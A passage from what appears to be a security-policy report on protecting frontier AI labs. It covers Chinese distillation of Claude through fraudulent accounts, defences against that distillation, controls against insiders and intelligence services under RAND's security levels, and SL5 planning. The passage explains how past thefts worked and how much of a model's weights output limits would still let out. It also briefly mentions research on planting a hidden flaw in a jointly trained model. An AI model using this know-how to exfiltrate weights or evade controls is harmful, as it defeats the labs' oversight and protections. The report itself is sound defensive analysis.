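The companies also seem to have chosen the targets themselves. They went after capabilities that sell, mainly coding and agents, and MiniMax's switch to a new model within a day looks like an engineering team's decision rather than a ministry's. DeepSeek's requests for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders reflect the state's wishes, but a Chinese company needs such answers to comply with censorship whether or not the state told it to copy Claude.

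There is no public sign that the government paid, and the companies would hardly have needed its money. At ten cents an exchange, all 16 million exchanges would have cost $1.6 million, which is little for companies that train large models. The advisory describes companies saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

When a company publishes a model that it trained on Claude's answers, anyone can use that model, including the army. Military researchers have also distilled American models directly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications in summer 2026 and found that several military-linked institutions had used the outputs of American models. Cheung describes a military unit, possibly in the Rocket Force, that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to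 train small models to summarise computer code.

If the unit's researchers did this as part of their jobs, a government body paid for it, and it counts as state-directed theft, if it was theft at all. But they took a modest skill from an old model and published what they had done. Some of Cheung's other examples may not belong in the argument. One paper, judging by its title, is about planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together, which is a different kind of attack. The military papers show that parts of the Chinese state distil American models for their own use, but not that the state directed DeepSeek or MiniMax to do it.

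When a developer closes an account, another account replaces it. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Persistent attempts usually suggest an intelligence service, but here each new attempt requires only a new account, so any determined company can keep trying.

That makes the campaigns opportunistic in origin, but it is unclear how far the Chinese government encouraged or tolerated them. The agencies claim only that they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". There is little doubt that the government has been aware of them since spring 2026. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message in April. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real intellectual-property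 theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. Since then, at least, the government has tolerated the conduct, even if it doesn't accept that it is theft. Whether it knew in 2024 is much less certain.

CyberScoop goes further, saying that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. The documents Reuters reviewed in November give this some support. In them, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. A company could follow that advice by distilling its own model, so the government is not necessarily encouraging theft.

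The House Select Committee on the CCP used stronger language in April, calling the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", but it did not say who directed it. Its main evidence of a state link is that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the authorities. The state could therefore read the prompts and answers, which is a good reason for concern. But those companies carry a large part of all Chinese internet traffic, so the state could read a great deal else in the same way. "State-adjacent" fairly describes almost any large company in China, so a developer can learn little from it about who chose the target.

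### Defences, and what they cost honest users

A developer can't stop distillation with its usual defences. Vetting staff doesn't help because the copyist doesn't need an insider. Cutting the servers off from the internet would protect the weights, but customers need to reach the model, and anyone posing as a customer can reach it too. A model is safe from outside copyists only while its developer keeps it for internal use. Preventing distillation falls to the people who manage accounts and watch for misuse, and a developer should budget for it separately from protecting its weights.

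Developers can start by checking who is opening an account and who is paying. Shared payment details helped expose DeepSeek. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. Real students and small companies must now prove more before they can use the model. Resellers weaken these checks by standing between the developer and the user. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one reseller supplies more than 70 smaller ones and handles over $1 million of model use a day. Much of this trade may be unrelated to distillation, since ordinary people in China also buy access through resellers.

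The next defence is to monitor account activity. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The accounts have to be examined together because Anthropic's figures work out at about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Small projects may go undetected, since someone who wanted 5,000 answers, as the Shanghai researchers did, could get them from eight such accounts.

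Even a good detector will flag honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its software flags 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts will be honest. With ten million accounts and the same number of fraudulent ones, that share rises to about 82 percent. A developer that closes every flagged account will therefore lose many honest customers. It would do better to ask for more proof of identity first, and to close accounts only when several signs point to fraud.

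Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. One way is to show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, though this makes the reasoning harder to check. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copyists so that they make worse training data. This is the most troubling defence when the suspicion is wrong, because the customer may rely on the slightly worse answers without knowing there is anything to complain about, as they would if their account were closed. A developer that uses this method should keep it for accounts it is nearly sure are copying, and never use it where a bad answer could hurt someone. Watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in the text, do less harm. They can carry over into a student model and help to show where it learned. However, they don't prevent the copying, and Cheung reports that researchers linked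 to the Chinese military have studied how to remove them.

Finally, developers can share what they see with each other. A campaign may spread its requests over several companies' models and cloud services, and the software behind it can switch to another route as soon as one is blocked, according to NSA, CISA and FBI. Each company then sees only part of the pattern. Anthropic said that other companies that had seen the same behaviour helped it confirm some of its attributions. Competition law limits what companies feel free to exchange, and customers may object if a developer passes on details of their accounts. It is better to start by sharing technical signs, such as the network addresses of known resellers or the wording of repeated prompts, because they reveal less about honest users than names and payment records do.

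## Security controls against self-motivated insiders and rival firms

A competitor that distils a model gets only what the model's answers reveal. An engineer at the lab can take the training recipe itself using his work account and laptop, and a rival firm can get it by hiring him. Such an insider already has access and a motive, but he usually has little money and no hacking team, and he may have only a few weeks before he leaves. Fairly ordinary controls can therefore do a lot to stop him.

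RAND's benchmarks for security against insiders are SL3 for weights and ISL3 for algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think security-conscious defence contractors already do most of what ISL3 requires, but they expect researchers to notice the constraints.

### Limiting what each person can reach

Least access means employees can open only what their current work requires. Under ISL3, the system checks a person's role, project and device before opening a file, and administrators' special rights expire after a set period. Researchers lose time waiting for permission when they change projects or want to check another team's result. Least access reduces what a thief can take but often won't prevent the theft. Dawn Cappelli, an insider-threat specialist at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, told Silicon UK that technical staff typically steal what they work on, during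 normal hours and with authorised access.

Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to whole areas of research. When the data researcher in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scenario asks about the training recipe, a lab at ISL2 relies on the recipe team's leader to send her a summary instead of the recipe. At ISL3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with its own codeword, access list and confidentiality agreement. A colleague inside the compartment writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. The transfer raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams.

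A data researcher who has seen only a summary of another team's recipe can take only that summary to a competitor. However, someone has to write the summary, and she may miss a connection that only she would have spotted in the full recipe. The lab has to apply the same access limits to its AI coding assistants, because an assistant that can read every repository may reveal one team's methods to another.

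Weights need stricter rules, which are practical because few people need the file. Under SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and RAND would let at most 20 people make copies. At least two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights, since an engineer who could edit it alone could remove the restrictions. This works only if the second approver checks the change. Linwei Ding got an intern at Google to swipe his badge for him, and a busy colleague might approve a senior engineer's request just as readily.

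Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights can use a server that limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a total limit of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is less than 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. Another of its examples, a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers, would allow up to 600 gigabytes a year, nearly a third of that model's weights. RAND also warns that a thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, so a lab should cap the total as well as each person's share. Output limits are much less effective at protecting insights, because they take up so little data. At 400 kilobytes an hour, another of RAND's example rates, a thief could take out two megabytes of training code in five hours.

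These rules would slow some research considerably. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids on an ordinary network. Researchers would have to adapt the software or use it in a room with no outside connections, and RAND would limit access to such a room to 50 people. Some of its experts said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

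### Blocking and noticing copies

ISL3 bans personal devices and, with rare exceptions, USB drives from research on insights. It allows browsers to reach only approved websites and restricts printing, screenshots and pasting into software the lab doesn't manage. These controls work without anyone having to decide whether an employee is a thief. Researchers will also notice them most often, for example when they want to try a new tool or paste an error message into an outside program.

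The lab can also log what people copy and look for anything unusual. Data-loss-prevention software inspects transfers for confidential material and can hold or block them. Behaviour-monitoring software learns what each employee normally does and raises an alert when that changes. Xiaolang Zhang's activity in an Apple database, at about 300 times his usual rate, is the sort of change it should catch. It would probably miss someone who copied a few files every day from his first week, because the copying would be part of his normal pattern. Logging takes little of researchers' time, but it reduces their privacy, and the lab has to pay people to read the alerts.

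### Outside jobs, resignations and warnings

A lab can ask staff to declare outside jobs, directorships and start-ups each year, and can search company registers and the web for the names of people with the most sensitive access. Neither of RAND's lists for this level mentions such a check, which is surprising. About 65 percent of the thieves covered by a research review that Eric Shaw co-wrote had already accepted a job with a competitor or started a company, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A thief can lie in the declaration, but he then has to keep his name out of public view, which is hard for a founder seeking investors. Honest staff lose little if the lab approves harmless side projects quickly.

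When someone resigns, ISL2 already requires the lab to cut off access promptly, recover its devices and confirm that the person has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts. The lab should also review what the person has copied recently, while it can still ask them about it. Cutting off access on the day of notice is safer, but it leaves work unfinished and may lead other staff to copy what they want before giving notice.

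Legal warnings cost little, but sources disagree about how well they work. RAND says that having employees sign a statement about the consequences of a leak appears to improve compliance. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a large share of thieves had signed intellectual-property agreements, and takes this as a sign that policy alone is ineffective. But those figures leave out people who signed and then decided not to steal. An employee who has signed an agreement consenting to monitoring and accepting that the company owns the work will also find it harder to object later.

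When an employee leaves for a rival firm, the lab can write to the firm to say that the person knows the lab's trade secrets. The firm then can't easily claim ignorance if it uses them. A firm with no business in the United States has less reason to heed the letter.

### The Google copying method against these controls

Ding pasted text and screenshots into Notes, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The table shows the likely result if each control had worked as intended.

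| Control | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least access and compartments | Stopped part of it | He would have lost documents outside his work, but his job gave him a reason to see others |
| Two-person approval for weights | Passed it | He took documents |
| Limits on pasting and screenshots | Stopped it, if Notes counted as unmanaged software | He could not have filled the notes |
| Labels on confidential files | Passed it | The new PDFs did not carry the old labels |
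| Block on personal cloud accounts | Stopped it | The uploads would have failed |
| Transfer logs | Recorded it | A log is useful only if someone reads it |
| Alerts on unusual copying | Recorded it, and could have cut it short | Nearly 600 files in ten weeks is about 12 per working day |
| Declaration of outside work | Passed it | He denied having another job when Google asked |
| Review on resignation | Recorded it, too late to prevent it | Most of the uploads were months old |
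| Signed warning | Passed it | He signed a false statement that he had deleted any confidential files |

Google had some of these controls. The original US Department of Justice indictment describes a data-loss-prevention system that "monitored and logged" certain transfers. In Ding's case, the system recorded the uploads but did not stop them. Blocking them would have been harder for Google than for most companies because Ding used Google's own cloud service. Google could not have blocked the whole website, so it would have needed to distinguish employees' personal accounts from their work accounts on the same service.

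ISL4 includes a stronger control against the PDF trick. The operating system marks any file made from a confidential one and blocks attempts to save it to an unapproved location. Building this is a large technical project, though, and a lab could stop the same uploads more easily by blocking the destination.

Even with a perfect block in place, Ding could have photographed his screen, as Jizhong Chen allegedly did at Apple. No control on the laptop can prevent that. Ding took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). At ten seconds a page, he could have photographed that many in about five and a half hours. The block would still be worth having, because he would have had to open every page, possibly in front of colleagues. ISL3's spot checks and rules against leaving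 papers on desks make this kind of copying a little riskier, but a researcher working at home can avoid most of them.

### Evidence from insider-threat research

The most useful figures on timing come from CERT, which has collected hundreds of insider crime cases from US courts. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) asked how many thieves a company could catch by reviewing only each departing employee's last weeks at work. They could use 26 of 93 intellectual-property cases, because in the rest either the events did not fit the question or the records lacked exact dates.

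For each case, they counted the days between the last known theft and the thief's departure, then fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, a review of the last *d* days before departure catches a share of cases equal to 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*, or about 46 percent for 30 days, 71 percent for 60 and 84 percent for 90. They report that the benefit of reviewing extra days drops sharply after about 130.

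These percentages are uncertain because the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, and they had not tried the method in a real company. They also assumed that a reviewer would recognise a theft in the logs, and left the question of how to distinguish theft from ordinary work to later research. The sample includes only people who left before anyone discovered the theft, so a lab can't learn from it how to find an employee who steals for years and stays.

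The method also counts only the last theft. Ding uploaded 66 files a few weeks before he resigned, so the method would have counted a 60-day review as a success. But according to VOA Chinese, the jury convicted him of thefts that ended in April 2023, about eight months before he left. The review would have helped Google only if those 66 files had led someone to search the older logs, which its first investigation failed to do. A lab should therefore keep logs for several years, review about four months of them for anyone leaving a sensitive job, and read all of them if anything suspicious turns up.

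Figures of this kind cover only thieves who were caught. The CERT database contains no case of a system administrator stealing intellectual property, but according to a chapter from a CERT guide on InformIT, administrators may be doing so undetected. Administrators are often the people best able to alter logs, so someone outside their team should hold a copy.

Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that software misses. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out. A lab should make such concerns easy to report, but it shouldn't treat every unhappy employee as a suspect. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek described disgruntlement and broken rules as warning signs, but said they had no controlled research comparing people who only intend to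 steal with those who do.

### What people carry in their heads

A researcher who has worked on a training recipe for two years can join a competitor and, without copying anything, remember which methods worked and, just as usefully, which failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. An exit interviewer can help by going through the topics the lab considers secret, but should do so aloud, because a written list would be a useful guide for the next employer.

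California law gives a lab little power to delay an employee's move to a rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids noncompete agreements, with narrow exceptions that mostly concern people selling a business. Since 2024 the state has also refused to enforce those signed elsewhere. The lab can sue if the employee discloses or uses a trade secret, but California courts won't block the new job merely because she would find it hard not to use what she knows. The same law lets the lab hire experienced people from its competitors, so many labs might not want to change it.

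The lab can offer to keep a departing employee on the payroll for a few months without access to new work. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as in the research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a recipe that cuts the computing power needed to a third gives a lead of about a year, and a six-month pause would use up half of it. But she can refuse the offer, and a competitor in a hurry will pay her to do so. Compartmentalisation is more dependable because it limits what she learns in the first place.

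Pay and fair treatment matter more here than any software. Shaw told Infosecurity Magazine that thieves are often disgruntled and leave in bad circumstances. A lab can reduce grievances by giving researchers proper credit and explaining why it turned someone down for promotion. Shares that staff receive over several years also give them something to lose. These measures won't keep someone when a state-funded firm offers several times their salary, as CXMT allegedly did with Samsung's engineers, but they should reduce the number of staff who look for such offers.

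### Does heavy monitoring drive away talent?

Researchers at leading labs can find another job quickly, and many chose the work because they like discussing ideas freely. If monitoring drives some of them to a competitor, they may legally take with them much of the knowledge that the monitoring was meant to protect. A lab could easily lose more from the departure of a few senior researchers than it gains from catching one thief.

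False alarms make this more likely. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom steal something in a given year. Software that flags four of the five and 2 percent of everyone else will flag about 100 honest people. If the lab questioned all of them as suspects, it would soon be known for treating employees that way.

Labs can rely partly on controls that don't involve watching people. A block on personal cloud accounts applies equally to everyone and doesn't require reading private messages. When software does raise an alert, an analyst can first check whether the person's current project explains the copying, and approach the employee only if it doesn't. Moore and colleagues insist that companies treat staff consistently. A lab that watched its Chinese-born researchers more closely would insult many honest people and miss thieves like Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's files to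 benefit himself and Uber.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security is costly, but disagreed about when it is worthwhile. For a lab that expects mainly self-motivated thieves, the strictest limits on collaboration are probably justified only for weights and a few very valuable recipes. Staff who don't work with these could work under the upload blocks and exit reviews, which interfere much less with how researchers talk to each other.

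## Security controls against intelligence services

A block on personal cloud accounts will stop many engineers acting alone, but an intelligence service facing the same block can recruit an administrator, break into a supplier or wait a year for a better opportunity. As RAND points out, extra defences against one kind of attack don't make up for a gap in another, because any one of them can be enough to reach the weights.

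### What a service can do that a lone thief can't

An intelligence service can recruit an employee by paying them or appealing to their politics. It can also trap them by asking for a favour that seems harmless, then telling them it was a crime and threatening to report it. Or it can plant a trained candidate whose degree and career may be real, so an ordinary background check would find nothing wrong. A service can also pressure the company itself, for instance through an investor who later demands access, so RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors.

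Services also keep stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND cites an estimate that a median of five years passes between an attacker finding such a flaw and an outsider discovering it. A lab might survive an attacker with two of these flaws but not an attacker with fifty, so RAND raises the number of independent layers of defence from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. If an operation had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one recruited administrator may have access to several.

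### Isolated networks and limits on output

At SL4, a lab keeps the weights only on machines that are physically isolated except for a few controlled connections. Each connection runs through a simple chip that can pass on a request for an answer but can't run other programs. Changes to the code that protects the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight.

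The limit on outgoing data moves from software into hardware, such as a low-capacity cable. RAND suggests limiting all outgoing data, including answers to customers, to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, this allows roughly 800 tokens a second, enough to serve 16 customers at 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a single server but not a data centre. A lab could instead run many small isolated setups, each with its own allowance, but a thief who got into 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each in a year. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether they would badly harm legitimate use.

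At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights would take place on a network with no outside connection. Several people would have to review anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave in a month. The review matters more than the cap, because a thief who stayed within the cap could still take the whole two-terabyte file in 40 months, or in ten months by storing each weight in a quarter of the space.

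Customers can't reach such a network, so RAND proposes serving them through a new device that would hold the weights and run the model but have no way of sending the weights out. It resembles the sealed modules that protect some of the internet's most important encryption keys. RAND knew of no working example of the device in 2024.

Since output limits do little to protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on stricter compartments. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone with full control of one team's servers can't read another team's files. At ISL5, nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and staff carry any transfer between them by hand, in pairs. An intelligence service then needs a separate operation against each compartment. These measures also hinder research more than those at ISL3.

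### Encryption, suppliers and shielded rooms

Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but the chips must decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs nothing except code that the lab has checked and signed. A dishonest machine administrator would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique in 2024, though it was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips.

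This protection still has gaps. According to the non-profit SL5 Task Force, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of it. Chipmakers also don't claim to stop attackers who can tamper with the hardware, which an intelligence service could do through a recruit in the data centre. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would reveal.

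Attackers can also get in through a lab's suppliers. SL4 requires the lab to audit the code inside all its hardware, and RAND calls network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so much outside code, so a lab would have to secure it or write its own. At SL5, software must come from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source, and hardware must come from a similarly short list of sources. ISL5 also requires different suppliers for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier doesn't expose them all. These two requirements conflict when only a few companies make suitable chips.

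Shielded rooms guard against eavesdropping, including the capture of radio signals that computers give off. An eavesdropper could steal a short insight or an encryption key this way, but not a weights file, which is far too large. ISL4 includes radio shielding, soundproof meeting rooms and noise generators on windows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which researchers recovered speech from video of the tiny vibrations it caused in objects such as a crisp packet. Level 5 requires protection equivalent to that of the rooms in which the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were worth the cost, while most experts from intelligence considered them essential.

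### Checks on people

At SL4, everyone who can use the lab's internal network comes under an insider-threat programme as strict as the one the US government requires for classified data. People with direct access to the weights undergo checks like those for people who work with US nuclear weapons.

ISL4 extends further into employees' private lives. Staff must get approval for foreign travel, a rule that might have alerted GE to the trip on which David Zheng met Xu Yanjun. They must also disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The security team compares travel, building entries and communications for suspicious patterns. People in powerful roles must take holidays, so that the colleague covering for them may notice something odd. The lab also plants slightly altered versions of documents, which can identify the source of a leak.

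ISL5 bans remote work on insights and may require people to live on site. It also limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared under one country's system, with no routine access for foreign staff. That could exclude some of the people who developed those insights.

There is a reasonable case for such close checks. A government can consult intelligence records that a company never sees. An intelligence service can also more easily pressure employees who have relatives or property in its country, so it will naturally approach them. If a lab doesn't ask about these ties, those employees are left to deal with the pressure alone.

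But nationality is a poor measure of that risk, because a US citizen may have parents in China and a Chinese citizen may have no close ties there. Many recruits have no family connection to the country they help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Ana Montes, who spied because of her political views, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money. Both were US citizens with security clearances. They also mention US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China in return for bribes.

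Suppose a service has recruited four of a lab's 2,000 researchers, including three of the 400 who are citizens of its country. Excluding all 400 would remove three thieves and 397 honest researchers. It would miss the fourth thief, and the service could look for replacements among the remaining 1,600. Competitors could hire the 397 experienced people the lab had excluded, some of whom might go to the country it was worried about. Others might leave before being excluded, especially Chinese-born researchers who remember the Justice Department's China Initiative. American law generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin. The exceptions mostly depend on a government requirement, so a private lab couldn't simply adopt the ISL5 rule on its own.

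A lab would do better to apply the same checks to everyone with the same access, and to ask about debts, foreign payments and relatives whom a government could threaten. These checks would still weigh more heavily on people with family in China, but they would also find an American administrator who is in debt. The lab could then decide case by case, perhaps letting someone do research on a model without administering its weights. It should also promise not to punish staff who quickly report an approach, even if they have already made a small mistake, because a recruiter who starts by asking for a harmless favour can trap them only while they are afraid to tell their employer.

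### What needs government help, and what takes years

RAND expects that a lab will probably need help from national-security agencies to put all the SL5 measures in place. The need varies by measure:

| Measure | Government help | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated servers and output limits | Not essential | Longer if the lab must redesign its data centres |
| Encryption while a model is running | Not essential; depends mainly on chipmakers | Years, if it needs new chips |
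| Trusted suppliers | Needed in practice at level 5, for recommendations | Years to check suppliers and set up separate ones |
| Shielded facilities | Advice on specifications; SL5 does not require official accreditation | Years to build |
| Cleared staff | Needed, unless the lab can arrange an equivalent check | Years to build up enough people |
| Protection of staff from coercion | Counter-intelligence support | Guards and reporting rules can start soon |

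RAND generally advises labs to finish one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But if a lab needs to move up several levels within a few years, RAND advises starting the slow projects early. A shielded building is one such project, so a lab that waits for proof that an intelligence service is targeting it won't have one ready when it needs it.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

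Anthropic has moved towards planning for attacks by states, but has not promised to withstand them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which included security measures designed to protect model weights from non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or sophisticated insiders. A lab could have met the standard in full and still been exposed to an operation like Xu's.

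Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. At the second threshold, the recommendation covers both attackers backed by leading states and malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

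Anthropic's own plans are narrower, and include experiments with extreme security and central records of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it aims to harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027 and doesn't say that this work will reach SL4. It could therefore have the kind of model for which it recommends SL4 before it has SL4 security.

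The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but an intelligence service could look for the same kind of weakness in a contractor.

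### Current work on SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants to give labs the option of reaching SL5 without making all of them pay for it now. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers and national-security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In the talk *Security* (2025), a co-leader said the aim was to make SL5 available to American labs within three years.

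*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of the SL5 Task Force's standard. It adapts a general US government catalogue of security controls to AI, and has 43 controls aimed at achieving SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Task Force started with buildings, hardware and staff because labs must start planning for them years in advance. If that preparation goes well, a lab should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

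The plan could still fail for technical reasons. If labs can't secure network links between data centres, they may have to move large amounts of data on physical media. The SL5 Task Force says this would severely restrict or rule out training one model across several sites. The group also doesn't know whether chips that meet its requirements will be available in time.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres, and called for one that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST held a workshop with talks on the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST has also released draft guidance. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this guidance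 as basic recommendations.

### Whether SL5 is out of reach

In 2024 RAND thought that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. According to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its own experiment from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements.

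An equally serious objection is that SL5 slows work and restricts staff. It puts security ahead of keeping systems running, so an engineer may not connect an outside device to an isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Researchers lose the freedom to work from home, travel and talk to colleagues about their work. A competitor with looser rules would move faster and could hire the people who disliked the restrictions. If the lab fell far enough behind, it would be paying to protect models that few intelligence services still wanted.

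The best response is to protect a small part of the lab at SL5 and leave the rest at a lower level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and says they can be built today with proven technologies. The facilities use strict partitions and one-way data links. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, where a model may have few users and security can matter more than convenience. This is consistent with RAND's 2024 verdict, because a facility that runs a finished model for selected users is much easier to isolate than an entire commercial lab.

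Anthropic's more recent experience gives the idea some support. By October 2026 it had prototyped its main work under extreme security and tested how much this would reduce productivity. It had started using some of the controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the matching physical security, and in its public update it doesn't say how much the restrictions slowed people down.

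A protected core works only if no copies elsewhere are easier to steal. If a lab trains a model on an SL3 cluster and then moves it to an SL5 facility, an intelligence service can steal it from the cluster before the move. If the lab also sells the same model from ordinary data centres, the service can steal it from those. The core therefore makes most sense for a model that the lab has decided not to release, and it has to protect the final training as well as the finished weights. Building such a core is harder than building the facility RAND describes, but still much easier than moving every researcher and customer to SL5.

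The core is less useful for protecting existing insights, because too many people may know them by the time the lab builds it. A lab would do better to start its next very sensitive project inside the core, with a small team that agrees to the restrictions beforehand.

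## Dividing a security budget when the attacker is unknown

A lab that can't afford to protect everything at SL5 has to choose which attackers to spend its money defending against. It usually can't tell whether an intelligence service will attack this year or an engineer is about to leave with its files, and past court cases are a poor guide to how likely each is.

### What the known cases leave out

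Older prosecution counts can make foreign spying look rarer than it is. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* found that more than 90 percent of early prosecutions under the act, the 1996 law that created both US trade-secret crimes, involved no foreign entity. A later study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, found that 48 percent of cases involved an alleged theft for an American company or person, and 34 percent involved one for a Chinese entity. These figures don't separate state-directed thefts from the rest, because a foreign entity can be a private company. They also cover only thieves who were caught, and intelligence services train their people to avoid that.

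Suppose investigators catch 20 percent of opportunistic thefts but only 2 percent of tasked ones, and the record contains nine opportunistic cases for each tasked one. The nine cases represent 45 thefts (9 ÷ 0.20), and the single tasked case represents 50 (1 ÷ 0.02). Tasked thefts would then be slightly more common than opportunistic ones, even though they make up only a tenth of recorded cases.

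These catch rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. For any catch rates, the true ratio of opportunistic to tasked thefts is the known ratio multiplied by the catch rate for tasked thefts and divided by the catch rate for opportunistic ones. The table applies this formula to the same nine-to-one record.

| Opportunistic thefts caught | Tasked thefts caught | True ratio, opportunistic to tasked | Tasked share of all thefts |
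|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 27 to 1 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 4.5 to 1 | 18% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.9 to 1 | 53% |
| 40% | 1% | 0.2 to 1 | 82% |

Even the top row is possible, because the FBI gives priority to spy cases and many companies never report an ordinary theft. The same record is therefore consistent with a tasked share anywhere from 4 to 82 percent.

The lack of any public case of a spy stealing a frontier model's weights is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. If each theft had a 2 percent chance of becoming public, there would still be a 36 percent chance that none of 50 thefts had become public.

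The KGB collected Western technology on a large scale for about a decade while American officials had only anecdotes to go on. It set up a unit for this in 1970, using lists of what Soviet industry and the armed forces wanted. Weiss, in *The Farewell Dossier*, recalls that he and a few other American officials suspected such a programme, but the people in charge of intelligence priorities told them there was "no evidence". In 1981 French intelligence recruited a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, who supplied 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 of the unit's officers and indicated that it had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what was on its lists. Weiss had reason to present this as a vindication, and the KGB may have exaggerated its results. Still, the case gives a lab good reason not to conclude that state theft is unlikely just because it has no record of any, though it doesn't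 show that any service is doing the same to AI labs now.

### Choosing between two packages

In this example, a lab can afford only one of two equally priced packages of controls. Package A is mainly upload blocks, alerts and exit reviews, and Package B is mainly isolated servers and supplier checks. The chance that an intelligence service attacks in a given year is *q*. All the numbers are illustrative.

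| Attacker | Yearly chance of an attempt | Success now | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Intelligence service | *q* | 50% | 45% | 20% |

Let *D*ₒ be the damage from an opportunist's theft and *D*ₛ the damage from a service's. The expected yearly loss is the chance of an attempt, times the chance of success, times the damage, added up over both attackers:

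- With A: 0.05*D*ₒ + 0.45*qD*ₛ
- With B: 0.15*D*ₒ + 0.20*qD*ₛ

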